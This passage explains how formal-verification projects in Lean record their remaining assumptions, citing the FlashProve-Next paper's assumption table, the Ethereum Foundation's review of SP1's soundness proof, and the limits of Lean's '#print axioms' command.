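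Developers can at least write down the gaps that remain. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proving the replies of commercial AI services, includes a list of its assumptions and a table that matches its claims with statements in Lean. The Lean files have 696 declarations and use only the standard axioms, with no compiled calculations and no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *FlashProve-Next* also states that one hypothesis about cheating rests on experiments and that no theorem uses it. The table shows which Lean statement belongs to each claim, but readers still have to check that the two say the same thing.

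The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of SP1, a system that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. SP1's developers had written of proving "correctness", but the Foundation concluded that they had proved only soundness, and only for certain processor instructions. That result also depends on assumptions. Some are standard, such as a correct Lean kernel and an accurate translation of the processor's official description. Others are specific to SP1, including that its memory behaves consistently and that the mechanism connecting its separately verified parts works. If that mechanism had a fault, SP1 could accept a false claim even if every proof about the individual parts were valid.

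A list maintained by hand can become wrong without anyone noticing, as libcrux's status page did. Lean's "#print axioms" command avoids this for axioms by deriving the list from the proof. But the command does not list the C compiler, the runtime library or an unverified archive reader, so somebody still has to keep that part of the list accurate by hand.
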